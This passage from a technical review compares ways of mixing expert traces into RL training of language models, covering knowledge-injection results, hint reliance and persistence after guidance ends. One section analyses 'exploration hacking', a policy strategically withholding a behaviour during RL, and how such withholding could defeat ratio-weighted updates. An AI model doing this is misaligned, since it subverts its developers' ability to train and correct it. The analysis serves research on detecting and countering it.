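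The tests include direct questions, questions that ask for several facts, and questions that require an inference, such as how many years passed between the two games. The policy answers without seeing the article. Inference questions are a good test of absorption because the policy can't answer them just by repeating a sentence from training.

Hou and colleagues first taught the model the facts with SFT. They then compared four ways of continuing on the same second set of questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column gives the share of COUNTER questions on which the old belief came back in at least one of five answers, so lower is better there:

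| Continued training | BLANK, one fact | BLANK, several facts | BLANK, inference | COUNTER, average | Old belief returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 | 19.4 | 39.6 |
| GRPO without the expert answer | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 24.9 |
| LUFFY | 35.2 | 9.6 | 16.4 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| SFT gradient times the advantage | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 43.7 | 24.1 |

BLANK's inference questions give the clearest evidence of absorption in these experiments. The untrained model answered 0.6% of them correctly without the article and 36.6% with it. The best method reached 31.7% without the article, so the model could reason with most of what it would have got from reading it.

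LUFFY did better than continued SFT on nearly every measure, but on inference questions it scored about half as high as the method that keeps full weight on unlikely tokens. Hou and colleagues attribute this to LUFFY's gradient vanishing on facts the policy hasn't learned. Their analysis leaves out LUFFY's shaping function, so it understates the gradient on the rarest tokens by a factor of about ten. The initial SFT must also have raised the probability of many of the tokens. The explanation may still be right, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the vanishing gradient, because the methods also differ in how they treat likely tokens.

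Plain GRPO averaged 1.8% on BLANK, below the untrained model's 4.3%, even though it started from a model already trained on the facts with SFT. In the corrected mathematics comparison, SFT followed by plain RL beat the mixed methods. RL on a model's own attempts can refine a skill that SFT has made fairly reliable, but it seems to hurt performance when nearly every attempt still fails.

GRPO did almost as well as the best method in the last column but gave few correct answers, so a policy can stop repeating an old belief without having learned the new one.

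More computation does not seem to explain the gap to supervised training. Hou and colleagues trained models with three earlier supervised methods for knowledge injection for up to 50 epochs, which took at least as much computation as their own method. Accuracy on COUNTER levelled off after about 15 epochs, well below 43.7%. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, however, their method's lead over the best of these methods was much smaller (30.5% against 27.2%), and they did not run LUFFY on that model. Facts are also a special case, because a policy can learn what year a game came out without learning a new way to reason.

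In Chen and colleagues' test with the invented drug, the policy trained with their full method recognised the drug as fictitious, which neither the expert answers nor the policy trained with SFT followed by RL did. But training and testing used the same question, so the result can't show whether the policy would use the fact when answering other questions.

### After the guidance stops

*Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) points out that guidance exists only during training, and the policy has to act without it afterwards. Most mixed-training experiments don't test how well a behaviour lasts once training continues without the expert. For example, LUFFY uses expert traces until the final training step on every problem where at least one rollout fails, and CHORD-μ keeps the weight of its SFT loss at 0.05 or above.

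SFT followed by RL tests whether the policy has absorbed the expert's behaviour, since the RL stage has no expert. In experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, RL after one epoch of SFT produced solutions about as long as those from RL alone and scored almost the same on AMC, though it scored three points higher on AIME 2025. When RL followed the best SFT run, the policy kept much more of the expert's solution length and a clear lead on AMC. The expert's behaviour may therefore need longer SFT to persist through RL.

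Chen and colleagues tested gradually withdrawing teacher outputs during training. They fine-tuned a model on 2,000 teacher outputs, then continued with mixed-policy RL in two versions. The first kept the teacher outputs throughout, while the second dropped a teacher output whenever one of the policy's own answers scored at least as high. Reward in the first version rose early and then levelled off, and the second ended substantially higher. The policy did not need permanent guidance to keep its gains, and the guidance may even have limited them. However, the experiment measured reward and did not track whether any particular behaviour survived.

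A policy trained with hints may fail once the hints are gone. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this risk with a quantity they call hint reliance:

ρ = log π(trace | problem, hint) − log π(trace | problem)

They average it over the successful attempts made with the hint. A hint such as "try factoring the left-hand side" should have low reliance, because the policy might have had the idea itself. A hint that gives the factors does the work for the policy and should have high reliance. If s is the success rate without the hint and s_hint the rate with it, they prove that

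s ≥ s_hint × exp(−ρ)

For example, with a hinted success rate of 50% and a reliance of 1.6, the policy must already succeed at least 10% of the time without the hint.

Xia and colleagues use low reliance as a sign that training on hinted attempts will carry over. But the bound applies only to the current policy and doesn't predict what the policy will learn from an update. It also implies that no hint can have low reliance on a problem the policy almost never solves. If the success rate is 0.1% without the hint and 50% with it, ρ must be at least 6.2.

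In practice, the method divides ρ by the length of the trace, so a ρ of 6.2 becomes 0.0062 for a 1,000-token solution. The bound doesn't hold for the divided figure, which can be small even when one decisive step depends entirely on the hint. The method still did better than GRPO and earlier hint methods on the two models trained, so the measure may be useful for choosing hints even without the bound.

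### A policy that withholds the behaviour

In the cases so far, the policy gives the expert's tokens a low probability because it lacks the skill or writes in another style. It might also do so for strategic reasons. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, define exploration hacking as an agent strategically altering its exploration during RL to influence the outcome of training. In their formal definition, the policy can produce the wanted behaviour but almost never does so on some of the training problems, which leaves RL little to reinforce on those problems.

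Adding expert traces puts the behaviour into the batch without the policy's help, but the weights still depend on the policy's own probabilities. What follows is an inference from the formulas and not an experimental result. With logit steps of a tenth of the push, as in the earlier calculations, an expert token needs this many steps to reach a probability of 0.5, leaving out the advantage:

| Method | Starting at 0.001 | Starting at 0.000001 |
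|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80 | 150 |
| LUFFY | 1,300 | 1,000,000 |
| Plain ratio | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |

Making the token a thousand times rarer adds about 70 steps under SFT, but multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand under the plain ratio. LUFFY's shaping helps by a factor of at most ten, and a policy under which the behaviour is ten times rarer could cancel that gain. With the old policy as the denominator, the update starts near full strength, but if the token stops at the clipping limit in every round, the rarer token needs about 72 rounds instead of 34.

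The policy could avoid a whole solution by giving a low probability to only the few words that start it. Each token's ratio is conditioned on the expert's earlier text, so the rest of the trace might still have a high probability. A ratio-weighted update would then mostly reinforce a continuation that is already likely once started, and would hardly change the probability of starting it.

The advantage can also stop a policy from absorbing the injected behaviour. A policy might earn full reward by a method other than the one the developers want. If all seven of its rollouts are correct, the expert trace in the group has an advantage of zero and contributes no gradient, whatever its importance weight. Methods that use the expert only after the policy fails have the same problem. Hints and prefixes depend on the policy even more, because the policy has to write a successful solution or continuation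 itself.

SFT, by contrast, needs no successful rollout, has no advantage that can fall to zero, and pushes hardest on tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. Jang and colleagues found that SFT on example traces quickly restored abilities in models they had trained to hold back. But the formulas only describe tokens in the training traces. A policy could learn to write the expert's solutions on problems that resemble the training problems and behave as before elsewhere, so the test would have to use contexts that the policy can't easily recognise as related to the training.

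### What would settle the question

The deciding experiment needs a behaviour that the base model lacks and a program can recognise. One candidate is an invented mathematical operation whose rules appear only in the expert traces. The test problems would combine it in new ways, so that a policy could not solve them by another method. Before training, the researchers would sample the base model thousands of times to check that it lacks the behaviour. If 3,000 attempts contain no success, its true success rate is probably below one in a thousand.

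They would then train copies of the model on the same traces with each weight: the plain ratio, LUFFY, RL-PLUS, CHORD-φ, the old policy with different clipping rules, and the SFT gradient times the advantage. SFT followed by RL would be the main comparison, and RL without traces would be the control. Every method should get the same amount of computation, including what it uses to generate rollouts, and have its learning rate tuned separately. Otherwise a method might score best only because it changed the policy more. Each run would also need several repeats.

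During training, the researchers would record the probability of expert tokens in held-out traces to check whether the weights act as the formulas predict. The main measure would be success on new problems, with no hints, prefixes or rules in the prompt and between one and a thousand attempts allowed. The researchers would then continue training with plain RL and no expert, on problems that don't need the operation, and repeat the same tests.

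Hou and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, but it covers facts and leaves out several of the weights. Further runs could start with a policy trained to avoid something it can already do. If the calculation is right, the ratio-weighted methods should fall further behind SFT the more thoroughly the policy avoids doing it.
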